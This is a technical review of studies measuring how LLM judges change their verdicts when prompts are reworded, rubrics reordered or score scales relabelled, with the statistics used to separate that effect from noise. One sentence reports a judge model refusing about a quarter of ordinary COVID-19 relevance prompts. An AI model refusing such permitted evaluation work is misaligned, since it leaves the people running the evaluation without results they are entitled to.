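Fleiss' kappa is suited to measuring agreement across repeated runs. It averages the share of matching verdict pairs across items, then corrects for chance agreement using the mix of labels in all runs combined. Every item must have the same number of verdicts. Kappa is misleading when a tester combines runs that used different prompt wordings, because a single number cannot separate disagreement caused by the wording from noise.

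Krippendorff's alpha allows missing verdicts and lets the tester choose how to measure disagreement. In the example, alpha is 0.43 with squared distances but 0.29 if every change counts equally, so a value is hard to interpret unless the report names the distance. Skipping missing verdicts is risky if the judge often refuses the most difficult or sensitive items.

Distance-weighted kappa usually squares the distance between two scores, so a four-point change counts sixteen times as much as a one-point change. This can make a judge look very steady when most of its changes are small. In JudgeSense, Gemma 4 31B gave the same coherence score under both wordings on 84.8% of items, and Bellibatlu and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.941. But a one-point change can reverse a pass-or-fail decision, so a team that uses a cutoff should also calculate the flip rate of that decision.

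### Four calls for each item

These measures can separate the effect of wording from noise only if the judge is run more than once with each wording. JudgeSense therefore uses four calls per item, two with wording A and two with wording B. The wording effect is the agreement between A and B minus the agreement between repeats of the same wording. If agreement is 85% between wordings and 95% between repeats, the wording effect is −0.10.

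The expected effect on a single item follows from the judge's probabilities. Let p be the probability of a particular verdict under wording A and q its probability under wording B. If the calls are independent, the chance that two calls agree is the sum, over all possible verdicts, of the probability that both return that verdict:

- Two calls with wording A agree with probability Σp².
- Two calls with wording B agree with probability Σq².
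- One call with each wording agrees with probability Σpq.

Repeat agreement is the average of the A and B repeats, so the expected wording effect is:

Σpq − ½(Σp² + Σq²) = −½ Σ(p − q)²

The expected effect is never above zero, because a square cannot be negative. A measured effect can be positive, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro's +0.008 on relevance, but such a value is best read as sampling error rather than evidence that rewording made the judge steadier.

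Leaving out the second B call would bias the result. Suppose a judge answers yes 60% of the time under prompt A and 90% of the time under the reworded prompt B. Two A calls agree with probability 0.52, two B calls with probability 0.82, and an A call and a B call with probability 0.58. Subtracting only the agreement between A calls from 0.58 would give +0.06, as if rewording had improved agreement. Subtracting the average of the A and B repeat rates, 0.67, gives the correct value of −0.09.

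Caching breaks the assumption that the calls are independent. Suppose a judge answers yes 60% of the time under both wordings, so the true effect of the wording is zero. If the provider returns stored replies to repeated prompts, repeat agreement becomes 1 while agreement between wordings A and B stays at 0.52, and the measured effect is −0.48. Ayyagari recommends turning caching off where the provider allows it. Adding a meaningless string to each prompt also prevents stored replies, but it slightly changes the wording.

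### How noise hides sensitivity

If a judge answers yes 60% of the time under wording A and 40% of the time under wording B, setting it to always pick its most probable answer would make it answer yes every time under A and no every time under B.

| Version of the judge | Repeat agreement | Agreement between A and B | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples its answers | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
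| Always picks the most probable answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The rewording shifted the judge's probabilities by the same amount in both cases, but the measured effect is 25 times as large without the noise. On a yes-or-no question, the effect equals minus the square of the change in the probability of yes, and here that square is 0.2² = 0.04. Squaring makes small shifts almost disappear. Without the subtraction, the effect would look too large, because the noisy judge's raw flip rate between the two wordings is 52% but would be 48% even if the wording stayed the same.

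Both problems can affect real judges. When Weng and colleagues applied a similar correction to safety judges, it removed most of one noisy judge's raw flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues observed the masking effect when they tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct API call and again through an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 in the harness, and agreement between wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The wording effect, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, although the judge had become less consistent on both measures. Across the four tasks, the effect shrank by 40% to 86%. The harness also sent items in batches of fifty, which may have influenced the verdicts in other ways.

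### The 0.90 rule

Because noise can make a sensitive judge look stable, Bellibatlu and colleagues report the wording effect but do not interpret it when repeat agreement is below 0.90. They set this limit after a pilot in which a misconfigured setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the entire effect. Of the 98 combinations of judge and task with a measured effect, 11 fell below the limit.

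The rule prevents a small wording effect from being mistaken for consistent scoring. When scoring coherence, GLM-5.2 had a wording effect of only −0.054, compared with −0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet GLM-5.2 gave the same score under both wordings on 61.6% of items, and Llama on 66.8%. GLM-5.2 repeated its score on just 67.0% of items even when the wording stayed the same, while Llama did so on all of them. A team that needs the same score under either wording would have no reason to prefer GLM-5.2.

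One objection to the rule is that it tends to favor larger effects, because it keeps only results with high repeat agreement, which is subtracted when calculating the wording effect. The researchers acknowledge this and also report the results without the rule. The average effect on coherence, the largest of the four tasks, then shrinks from −0.181 to −0.158 but doesn't disappear, and the averages for the other three change by 0.005 or less.

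The 0.90 cutoff also has no special mathematical basis. For yes-or-no questions, the size of the wording effect cannot exceed twice the repeat agreement, minus one. With repeat agreement of 0.52, the limit is 0.04, as in the example above. At 0.90 the limit is 0.80, well above any effect in JudgeSense. The better argument for a strict cutoff is that noise and rewording probably change the same close calls, so noise on a few items could hide much of the effect. Reporting both agreement figures lets readers apply a different cutoff.

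### Resampling by item

A wording effect estimated from 250 items would have a different value if estimated from another 250. The bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary by drawing new samples from the existing data. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw 250 items at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the effect. They do this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

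The resampling draws whole items, each with all its calls. In the relevance task, each of the 250 items appears in both candidate orders and so has two rows of data. Treating the 500 rows as independent would count much of the evidence twice and could make the interval up to 29% too narrow. Items can also be related to one another. The 250 coherence summaries came from only 92 news articles, and the 250 relevance items from 50 medical topics. Resampling whole articles or topics widened the intervals for the average effects by no more than 0.002, so this overlap mattered little here. Judges from the same developer are not independent either, which matters when a study combines several of them.

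### The smallest detectable effect

An interval that includes zero does not show that a judge is insensitive to wording, because the test may have been too small to detect an effect. The smallest detectable effect is the size that a test would distinguish from zero 80% of the time, using the usual 95% confidence level:

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation of the effect across items, divided by the square root of the number of items. With 250 items and a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.25 ÷ √250, or about 0.016. The smallest detectable effect is therefore about 0.044. A perfectly repeatable judge would have a standard deviation of 0.25 if rewording changed its verdict on about 7% of items.

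Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many items. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat effects smaller than 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. On yes-or-no questions, an effect of 0.02 could come from a complete reversal on 2% of items or from a shift of 14 percentage points in the probability of yes on every item. With the same standard deviation, detecting it would take more than 1,200 items. In JudgeSense, 36 of the 87 results that passed the 0.90 rule were smaller than their own smallest detectable effect, so those 36 don't establish whether the judges were stable.

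The 0.02 threshold is also more useful than a test against zero. Almost any change in wording has some true effect on the probabilities, so with enough items a tester could find a statistically significant effect for nearly every judge, even when the effect is too small to influence any decision.

### Item response theory

The four-call design compares verdicts directly, while item response theory estimates the quality of each answer and the behavior of each prompt from the same set of scores. The theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies it to seven judges from 2024 and 2025, treating answers as the students and versions of the prompt as the questions.

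The study uses the graded response model, which is designed for ordered scores. The probability that an answer receives a score of at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the estimated quality of the answer, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of at least k, and α is how sharply the judge separates answers near that point. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, but an answer keeps the same θ under all of them. Suppose a summary has θ = 1, and the original prompt has α = 2 and β₄ = 0.5. The summary then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the prompt raised β₄ to 1, the chance would fall to 50%.

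Besides the original prompt, each judge received three altered versions:

- The typo version misspelled up to five words that another model, Qwen3 8B, had given the most attention. For example, "ONLY" became "LONLY".
- The newline version added up to three line breaks.
- The synonym version replaced five verbs or adjectives, such as "evaluate" with "assess" and "aware" with "cognizant".

The researchers calculated two main statistics, prompt consistency and marginal reliability. For prompt consistency, they measured how much θ varied among answers with the same score, averaged this over the scores, and repeated the calculation for each of the four versions of the prompt. They then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their mean, and accepted a value of 0.10 or less. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between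 answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. It had to be at least 0.70.

Lower values in the table mean greater consistency. No judge met both standards on every criterion. The researchers conclude that larger models are more consistent on text tasks, but their results for SummEval, the set of news summaries, only partly support this.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 30B |
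|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Consistency | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The larger Qwen3 model was more consistent than the smaller one on all four criteria, but GPT-4o was much less consistent than GPT-4o mini on coherence. On HelpSteer-2, a set of chat replies, the larger Qwen3 model did worse than the smaller one on three of five criteria.

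Judges that scored images were the most sensitive to prompt changes, with sensitivity values from 0.16 to 1.32, but their marginal reliability was high, from 0.80 to 0.96. A judge can therefore separate good answers from bad ones clearly even when the prompt affects how it uses the scale.

Adding detailed definitions of the criteria helped some judges. When GPT-4o rated how natural a chat reply sounded, its value fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and then to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the same request for reasoning made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five criteria. Some of the instability could also come from the original SummEval prompt, which, as printed in the paper, asks for a score from 1 to 3 in one place and from 1 to 5 in another.

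The consistency statistic can also miss a change that matters. If a typo lowered every score by one point, answers that had the same score before would still have the same score after. The variation within each group would not change, so the judge would appear perfectly consistent even though every score had changed. The β values would reveal the shift, which is a reason to report them alongside the consistency statistic.

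The design also has no baseline for noise, because the four versions of the prompt do not include a second copy of the original. The judges ran at temperature 0, but Ayyagari's results show that this does not guarantee identical verdicts. Some of the inconsistency attributed to typos and synonyms may therefore be run-to-run variation. Adding an unchanged copy as a fifth version would measure that variation.

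## Rewording the instruction

Rewording the instruction changes a judge's verdicts more on some tasks than on others. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges and subtracted run-to-run variation from the results. Rewording had the largest effect when judges scored the coherence of summaries and the smallest when they compared the relevance of two passages.

### JudgeSense results by task

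| Task | Possible answers | Judges | Average wording effect | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | −0.332 to −0.062 |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 | −0.140 to −0.012 |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | −0.045 | −0.131 to 0.000 |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | −0.034 | −0.114 to +0.008 |

The averages leave out judges that repeated their verdicts on fewer than 90% of items. An effect of −0.181 means that about 18 more summaries in every 100 got a different score when the wording changed than when the judge read the same prompt twice.

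The coherence instructions differ very little. One reads "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)", and another reads "Score this text's coherence: 1 (incoherent) through 5 (very coherent)". Yet the median judge gave the same score under its two wordings on only 76% of summaries. Most changes were a single point.

Rewording the instruction reduced agreement most on coherence for 14 of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks. For the other two, Magistral Small and Mistral Medium, agreement fell slightly more on factuality, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

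All four averages exceed the researchers' threshold of 0.02 for practical importance, but only coherence and factuality clearly do so once the analysis accounts for similarities between judges from the same developer. The effect also depends on the judge. On coherence, the most and least sensitive judges were 0.270 apart, while a typical judge's effects on its best and worst tasks were 0.146 apart.

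Rewording can also change whether a judge answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which are about COVID-19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. JudgeSense leaves refused items out of the agreement score, so Sonnet's true agreement between wordings could be anywhere from 0.486, if every missing pair disagreed, to 0.746, if every missing pair agreed. A team that drops refusals without reporting them would hide this uncertainty.

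The benchmark has no OpenAI judges, and most of its models are small or mid-sized. All the prompts are in English, so the results may not hold in other languages.

### Why coherence scores changed most

A five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its verdict than a yes-or-no question does. To measure how much this matters, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the coherence scores they already had and converted 4 and 5 to "high" and 1, 2 and 3 to "low". Some changes then disappear:

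| Score under wording A | Score under wording B | Five-point scale | Two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | Changed | Same |
| 1 | 3 | Changed | Same |
| 3 | 4 | Changed | Changed |

The average effect shrank by 59%, from −0.181 to −0.074. Of the four tasks, the effect was still largest on coherence, at about 1.3 times the effect on factuality, down from about three times.

The 59% figure depends on where the researchers split the scale. A five-point scale has four boundaries between neighboring scores, and the conversion keeps only the one between 3 and 4. If one-point changes were spread evenly across the boundaries, the conversion would remove 75% of them. The smaller drop suggests that many changes were between 3 and 4. This is plausible because 4 was the most common human score, so many summaries were probably near that boundary. Splitting the scale between 1 and 2 might have removed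 far more.

The conversion also can't show how the judges would have scored if the instruction had offered only "high" and "low". The two-value scale makes the choice easy when a judge could give either a 4 or a 5, but not when it could give either a 3 or a 4.

A small effect on a two-answer task doesn't prove that a judge is stable either. Suppose rewording lowers a judge's probability of answering yes from 0.95 to 0.60. At temperature 0 the judge still answers yes, so the test records no change. The small effect on relevance could mean that judges are stable when comparing passages, or that two possible answers are too few to reveal the shift.

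Judges were also least accurate on coherence. Only 6 of the 25 matched the rounded average of the human scores on at least 40% of summaries. Always answering 4 would have matched it on 34.8%. Many summaries may have no clearly correct score, which would make the judges' scores more sensitive to wording.

### The Prompt Lottery study

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compares five wordings per item, rather than the two in JudgeSense: an original prompt and four paraphrases. It tests five judge models (GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL 30B) on 12 datasets, at a temperature of almost zero. The tasks include yes-or-no questions about dialogue, 1–5 scores for factual answers and summaries, and 1–10 scores for chat replies.

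Claude 3 Opus wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked in several ways that they asked for the same judgment:

- Human reviewers read them to confirm that the task had not changed.
- Three language models rated the similarity of each pair of prompts, with averages from 79% to 84%.
- A program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, although the prompts shared relatively few words.
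- Three people rated whether each pair required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 out of 100.

These checks did not catch every difference. The original prompt for rating chat replies lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One paraphrase replaces these with accuracy and completeness, and another with clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A clear but shallow reply could deserve a different score under each prompt. In two of the summary tasks, one paraphrase includes a reference summary that the original prompt lacks.

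The table shows how well each judge's verdicts agreed across the five prompts, measured by Fleiss' kappa. When these judges received the same prompt five times, their average kappa was 0.89.

| Task | Average kappa | Lowest and highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported by the evidence? (1–5) | 0.69 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Is the answer correct? (1–5) | 0.47 | 0.20, 0.85 |
| Does it convey the same content as a reference? (1–5) | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.54 |
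| Is the reply interesting? (yes or no) | 0.39 | 0.15, 0.55 |
| Is the reply specific? (yes or no) | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.55 |
| Is the reply understandable? (yes or no) | 0.31 | 0.15, 0.60 |
| How good is the reply overall? (1–10) | 0.28 | 0.20, 0.42 |
| Is the reply of good quality? (yes or no) | 0.26 | 0.16, 0.41 |

Agreement was highest when the judge had to check an answer against evidence. The five prompts for that task are also almost identical in meaning, while the prompts for overall quality list different criteria. Some of the gap between 0.69 and 0.28 may therefore come from changes in meaning rather than wording.

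Subasic and colleagues argue that differences in meaning don't explain the changes in verdicts, because pairs of prompts with more similar meanings did not produce more similar verdicts (the correlation was only −0.11). But nearly all the similarity scores were between 0.92 and 0.95, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. The scores also can't be very sensitive to changed criteria if prompts about different qualities still score as nearly identical.

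The researchers compared prompt features such as the role given to the judge, the layout of the criteria and the strictness of the output format. None consistently raised agreement between judge models once the researchers accounted for the other features.

### Comparison with human raters

A drop in the judges' agreement would matter less if people reacted to rewording in the same way. To test this, ten annotators scored 650 items using the paraphrased instructions, with at least three people per item. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, twice the judges' average of 0.40. The gap is striking because the human figure includes disagreements between people, while each judge model was compared only with itself.

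The gap may be smaller than it looks. Subasic and colleagues describe the human figures as "normalized to 0–1". If they rescaled a measure that normally runs from −1 to 1, a reported 0.80 would be an ordinary kappa of 0.60. The annotators would still have been more consistent than the average judge.

### Reconciling the kappa figures

The judges' agreement averages 0.40 in the study's detailed results, but the main text reports a fall from 0.89 to 0.24. It also gives 0.21 for yes-or-no tasks and 0.28 for the others. These lower values are not simple averages of the detailed results, which average 0.34 for the four yes-or-no tasks and 0.46 for the other four.

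The most likely explanation is that the detailed results measure each judge model separately, while the lower values combine the verdicts of all five models. A chart caption in the paper refers to consistency "both across models and prompts". If this explanation is right, the 0.24 includes disagreements between models such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o that are unrelated to wording. The detailed results also leave out three summary tasks, which could explain part of the difference on the tasks that are not yes-or-no.

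The better estimate of sensitivity to wording is therefore 0.40. A fall from 0.89 to 0.40 is still large, but kappa can exaggerate the change in verdicts. On yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt gave the same verdict as the majority of the five prompts in 94.7% of cases. One answer probably dominated, which lowers kappa. Agreement was lower on tasks with more than two possible answers, where the original prompt's score matched a majority in only 44% of cases and no score had a majority in 41%.

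### Whether newer judges are steadier

Subasic and colleagues conclude that older and newer models are both sensitive to paraphrasing. They base this on GPT-4o's and GPT-5.1's judgments of 400 examples from three datasets under five prompts each. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.82 on objective tasks, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries.

These figures measure how often the two models agreed with each other, not how often either one changed its verdict after a rewording. Suppose GPT-5.1 gave each summary the same score under all five prompts, but always scored one point lower than GPT-4o. The kappa between them would be low even though wording had no effect on GPT-5.1. Kappa could also be high if rewording changed both models' verdicts in the same way. To test the effect of wording on GPT-5.1, the researchers could use the verdicts they already have to calculate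 how consistent its scores are across the five prompts.

JudgeSense allows a more direct comparison, because it includes older and newer judges from the same developers. The table gives their wording effects.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.298 | −0.062 | −0.220 | −0.330 |
| Factuality | −0.100 | −0.016 | −0.048 | −0.102 |
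| Relevance | −0.058 | −0.012 | −0.046 | −0.070 |
| Preference | −0.027 | −0.019 | −0.015 | −0.131 |

The newer Gemini model was less sensitive to wording on every task. Its repeat agreement on coherence was lower, at 0.902 compared with 0.986, which alone could make the wording effect look smaller. But its raw agreement between wordings rose from 0.688 to 0.840, so the improvement was real. Among the Llama models, the newer Scout was more sensitive on all four tasks. Scout also differs from Llama 3.3 70B in size and design, so being newer may not be the reason.

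Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. The Gemini results suggest that newer judges can be much less sensitive to wording, but the Llama results show that a team can't assume this without testing.

### A test with closely matched answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also tested OpenAI judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on ten questions with two prompts. On every question, each judge compared two answers 20 times per prompt, with the answers in random order. The answer that won more often differed between the prompts on two of the ten questions for GPT-4o mini and three for GPT-4.1 mini.

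That 25% is a rough estimate. The 20 cases are not independent, because both judges saw the same questions, and even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%. Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. Across all 29 questions, the judges gave the first group of answers an average of 9.3 out of 10 and the second group 9.4. Verdicts on clearly unequal answers would probably change less often.

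The two prompts also differ in more than wording. One tells the judge to be impartial, while the other tells it to be fair and unbiased and adds step-by-step instructions. These steps may change how the judge reaches its verdict, so the test cannot separate their effect from the effect of the rewording.

Random variation could explain some of the changes, because the judges ran at temperature 1 in the main experiment, where identical prompts often led to different verdicts. If a judge preferred one answer with probability 0.6 under both prompts, two sets of 20 runs would have opposite winners about 19% of the time. But few questions were that close. In the main experiment, the winner of 20 runs matched the winner of all 50 about 97% of the time. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain all five changes, although ten questions are too few to say how many it explains.

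### When scores change but conclusions do not

Many scores can change without affecting the conclusion a team draws from them. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored summaries for completeness with two prompts, one of which omitted the list of valid scores. About 30% of the scores changed by one point. Yet for 439 of 495 summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro either matched the human score under both prompts or differed from it under both.

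This measure of stability is lenient. If the human score is 5 and the judge's score changes from 2 to 3, the item counts as stable because the judge was wrong both times. Stronger evidence comes from the system that Li and colleagues built, which selects several judges for each item and averages their scores. Its combined scores barely changed. The study did not compare these changes with those from repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the 30% may be ordinary noise.

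Subasic and colleagues also found that correlations with human scores hardly depended on the prompt. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best of the five prompts beat the original by at most 0.02. Changes on individual items can cancel out in a correlation, as in the invented example of ten summaries in the first section.

Rankings were less predictable. Subasic and colleagues had a judge score four systems, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, on 100 examples per task under each of the five prompts. The table compares the rankings from different prompts, and a τ of 1 means the order never changed.

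| Task | Average Kendall's τ | Prompt comparisons with rank changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0% |
| G-Eval, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10.0% |
| Overall quality, persona dialogues | 0.80 | 10.0% |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 40.0% |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% |

On SQuAD v2, a test of reading comprehension, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the prompt, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth. The rankings changed even though SQuAD v2 correctness was one of only two cases in which the judges' average agreement across prompts reached the commonly accepted level of 0.61. Agreement was much lower across the prompts for overall quality, but the ranking on DailyDialog never changed.

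The likely reason is that the systems' scores were closer together on SQuAD v2. It takes fewer changed verdicts to reverse a small lead than a large one. Suppose a judge passes 71 of system A's 100 answers and 69 of system B's. If a second wording changes ten verdicts for each system, the flip rate is 10%, but whether A stays ahead depends on the direction of the changes.

| Changes under the second wording | A passes | B passes | Leader |
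|---|---|---|---|
| Each system loses 5 passes and gains 5 | 71 | 69 | A |
| Each system loses 8 passes and gains 2 | 65 | 63 | A |
| A loses 6 and gains 4; B loses 4 and gains 6 | 69 | 71 | B |

In the first row, the changes cancel out. In the second, the new wording makes the judge stricter with both systems, so their scores fall but their order stays the same. In the third, a small difference in direction reverses the ranking.

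If each change were equally likely to add or remove a pass, B would overtake A about 25% of the time and tie with it 16% of the time. If A led by ten answers instead of two, B would overtake it less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same two-percentage-point lead and flip rate, B would overtake A about 7% of the time.

Adding questions does not help if the new wording consistently favors one system. For example, an instruction that mentions completeness might raise the scores of a system that writes long answers. That advantage would recur across questions instead of canceling out.

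The ranking results on SQuAD v2 also do not include repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the rank changes that Subasic and colleagues attribute to wording could be noise. In Ayyagari's tests, one judge often changed its top three even when the prompt stayed the same.

### Whether prompt sensitivity is an artifact

Earlier studies found that rewording test questions can also sharply change the benchmark scores of the models being evaluated. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring methods, which mark correct answers wrong when their form is unexpected.

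One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the prompt for each. On multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options and ignores what the model would write. By this method, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash instead read each full reply and compared it with the correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

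(The paper gives the range of the judge-based scores as 17 points. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can't be that far apart, so the intended figure was probably 1.7.)

Model rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different prompts.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
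|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of numbers, because they cover the same models. For those models, the judge raised the correlation on GPQA Diamond to 0.50. Adding three proprietary models raised it to 0.90, but these were probably far enough ahead of the open models to keep their ranks under any prompt.

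Scoring can be flexible without a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional method uses algebra software to recognize equivalent answers. The rankings were equally stable with this method and with the judge, at 0.96.

Some sensitivity remained even when people did the grading. Annotators read the replies to all 12 wordings of 50 questions from each benchmark. The 12 replies were all correct or all wrong on 73% of the questions, but on the other 27%, at least one wording changed whether the model answered correctly. Hua and colleagues' argument is therefore persuasive for much of the reported sensitivity, but not all of it.

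It also doesn't show how sensitive the judge itself is to wording. Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts for the tested models but kept the judge's instruction the same for each benchmark. Their judge also had the correct answer to compare with each reply, which is an easier task than scoring coherence without one. Bellibatlu and colleagues raise the first point in their reply, arguing that replacing a rigid scoring method with a judge makes it more important to know whether the judge's verdicts depend on wording.

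JudgeSense adds that it reads the judge's replies strictly, so lenient scoring cannot inflate the effect. But Hua and colleagues object to strict scoring. JudgeSense counts a reply that its software can't read as a disagreement, even if a person could tell which answer the judge meant. Fewer than 1% of any judge's coherence replies were unreadable, so this cannot explain the effect on coherence, the largest in the benchmark. On relevance, up to 9% of a judge's replies were unreadable among the judges included in the average, so strict scoring could account for part of that much smaller effect.

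## Changing the rubric, the score labels and the scale

Reversing the order of a rubric's five descriptions, or labeling them A to E instead of 5 to 1, doesn't change which description fits an answer. A judge that follows the descriptions should therefore return equivalent scores.

### Reordered rubrics and new labels

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested four such changes on five judges from 2024 and 2025. They had noticed the problem at work when they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant, and the judge's scores for unrelated answers shifted. Their standard prompt listed the score descriptions from 1 to 5. The variants reversed this list, shuffled it, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals.

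The table gives flip rates against the standard prompt on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers.

| Judge | Reversed | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

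Across the study's four datasets, GPT-4o's flip rates ranged from 16% to 28%. The highest rate for any judge was 52%, for Qwen3 32B with Roman numerals on MT-Bench. Most changes were small. When GPT-4o changed a score under the reversed list, the average change was 1.2 points.

These figures include the judges' own noise, because the researchers never compared two runs of the standard prompt. The judges ran at temperature 0, but writing feedback before each score left more room for noise. In a later study, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts twice and found that GPT-4o mini changed 6% of its scores on BiGGen Bench, while GPT-5 mini changed 19%. If GPT-4o is about as repeatable as GPT-4o mini, the new order still explains most of its 24% flip rate, but for a judge as noisy as GPT-5 mini, noise could explain most of a rate that high.

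These changes sometimes made a judge's scores correlate better with human ratings. Two of the datasets have human ratings, which gives eight comparisons per judge. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with the human scores rose in seven of them, on BiGGen Bench from 0.567 to as high as 0.595, while Qwen3 8B's fell in seven.

Li, Dou and colleagues therefore recommend trying unconventional formats, such as a descending list or letter grades, but avoiding a shuffled list. The evidence for this advice is weak. Most differences in correlation are below 0.03, the best format varies from judge to judge, and GPT-4o achieved its 0.595 with the shuffled list.

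Qwen3 32B changed 52% of its scores, but their Spearman correlation with GPT-4.1's reference scores rose from 0.696 to 0.716. This may be because the judge became stricter or more lenient with nearly every answer.

### Choosing by position

The order of a rubric affects scores partly because a rubric that describes each score resembles a multiple-choice question, and language models can favor an option because of its position in a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* using ten orderings of a five-point rubric, with every score appearing in every position twice. A judge that considers an answer worth a 4 should choose 4 wherever it appears in the list, and would therefore choose each position in 20% of the orderings.

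On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS 120B chose each about 20% of the time. When scores are listed in the usual ascending order, a judge that favors the last position will tend to give higher scores, because the last option is a 5, and reversing the list makes the same judge give lower ones.

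Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two, three, five and nine score levels and found some position bias on every scale. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels. The order of the criteria also shifted scores when one prompt asked for scores on several criteria.

Changing the order of the rubric changed which of four replies came first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties rather than real reversals. A judge that gives whole-number scores will often tie two replies for first place, and averaging its scores over ten orderings can break the tie.

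### When 1 means excellent

Reordering the list doesn't change what each number means. Kim and colleagues reversed the meanings, so that 1 stood for excellent and 5 for the worst quality. To compare the two versions, they subtracted each reversed score from the sum of the lowest and highest scores, which is 6 on a 1–5 scale. A judge that rates an answer excellent on both scales gives it 5 on the normal one and 1 on the reversed one, which converts to 6 − 1 = 5. A judge that gives 4 both times, regardless of what the number means, ends up with a 4 and a 2.

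The table shows results for six of the seven judges on SummEval. The loss is repeat agreement minus agreement after reversal, so it is the wording effect with the opposite sign.

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Agreement after reversal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
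| GPT-5 mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Across five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, by more than 0.02 in 30 of them. GPT-5.4's agreement did not fall on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers, but it fell by 0.155 on MT-Bench, which used a ten-point scale.

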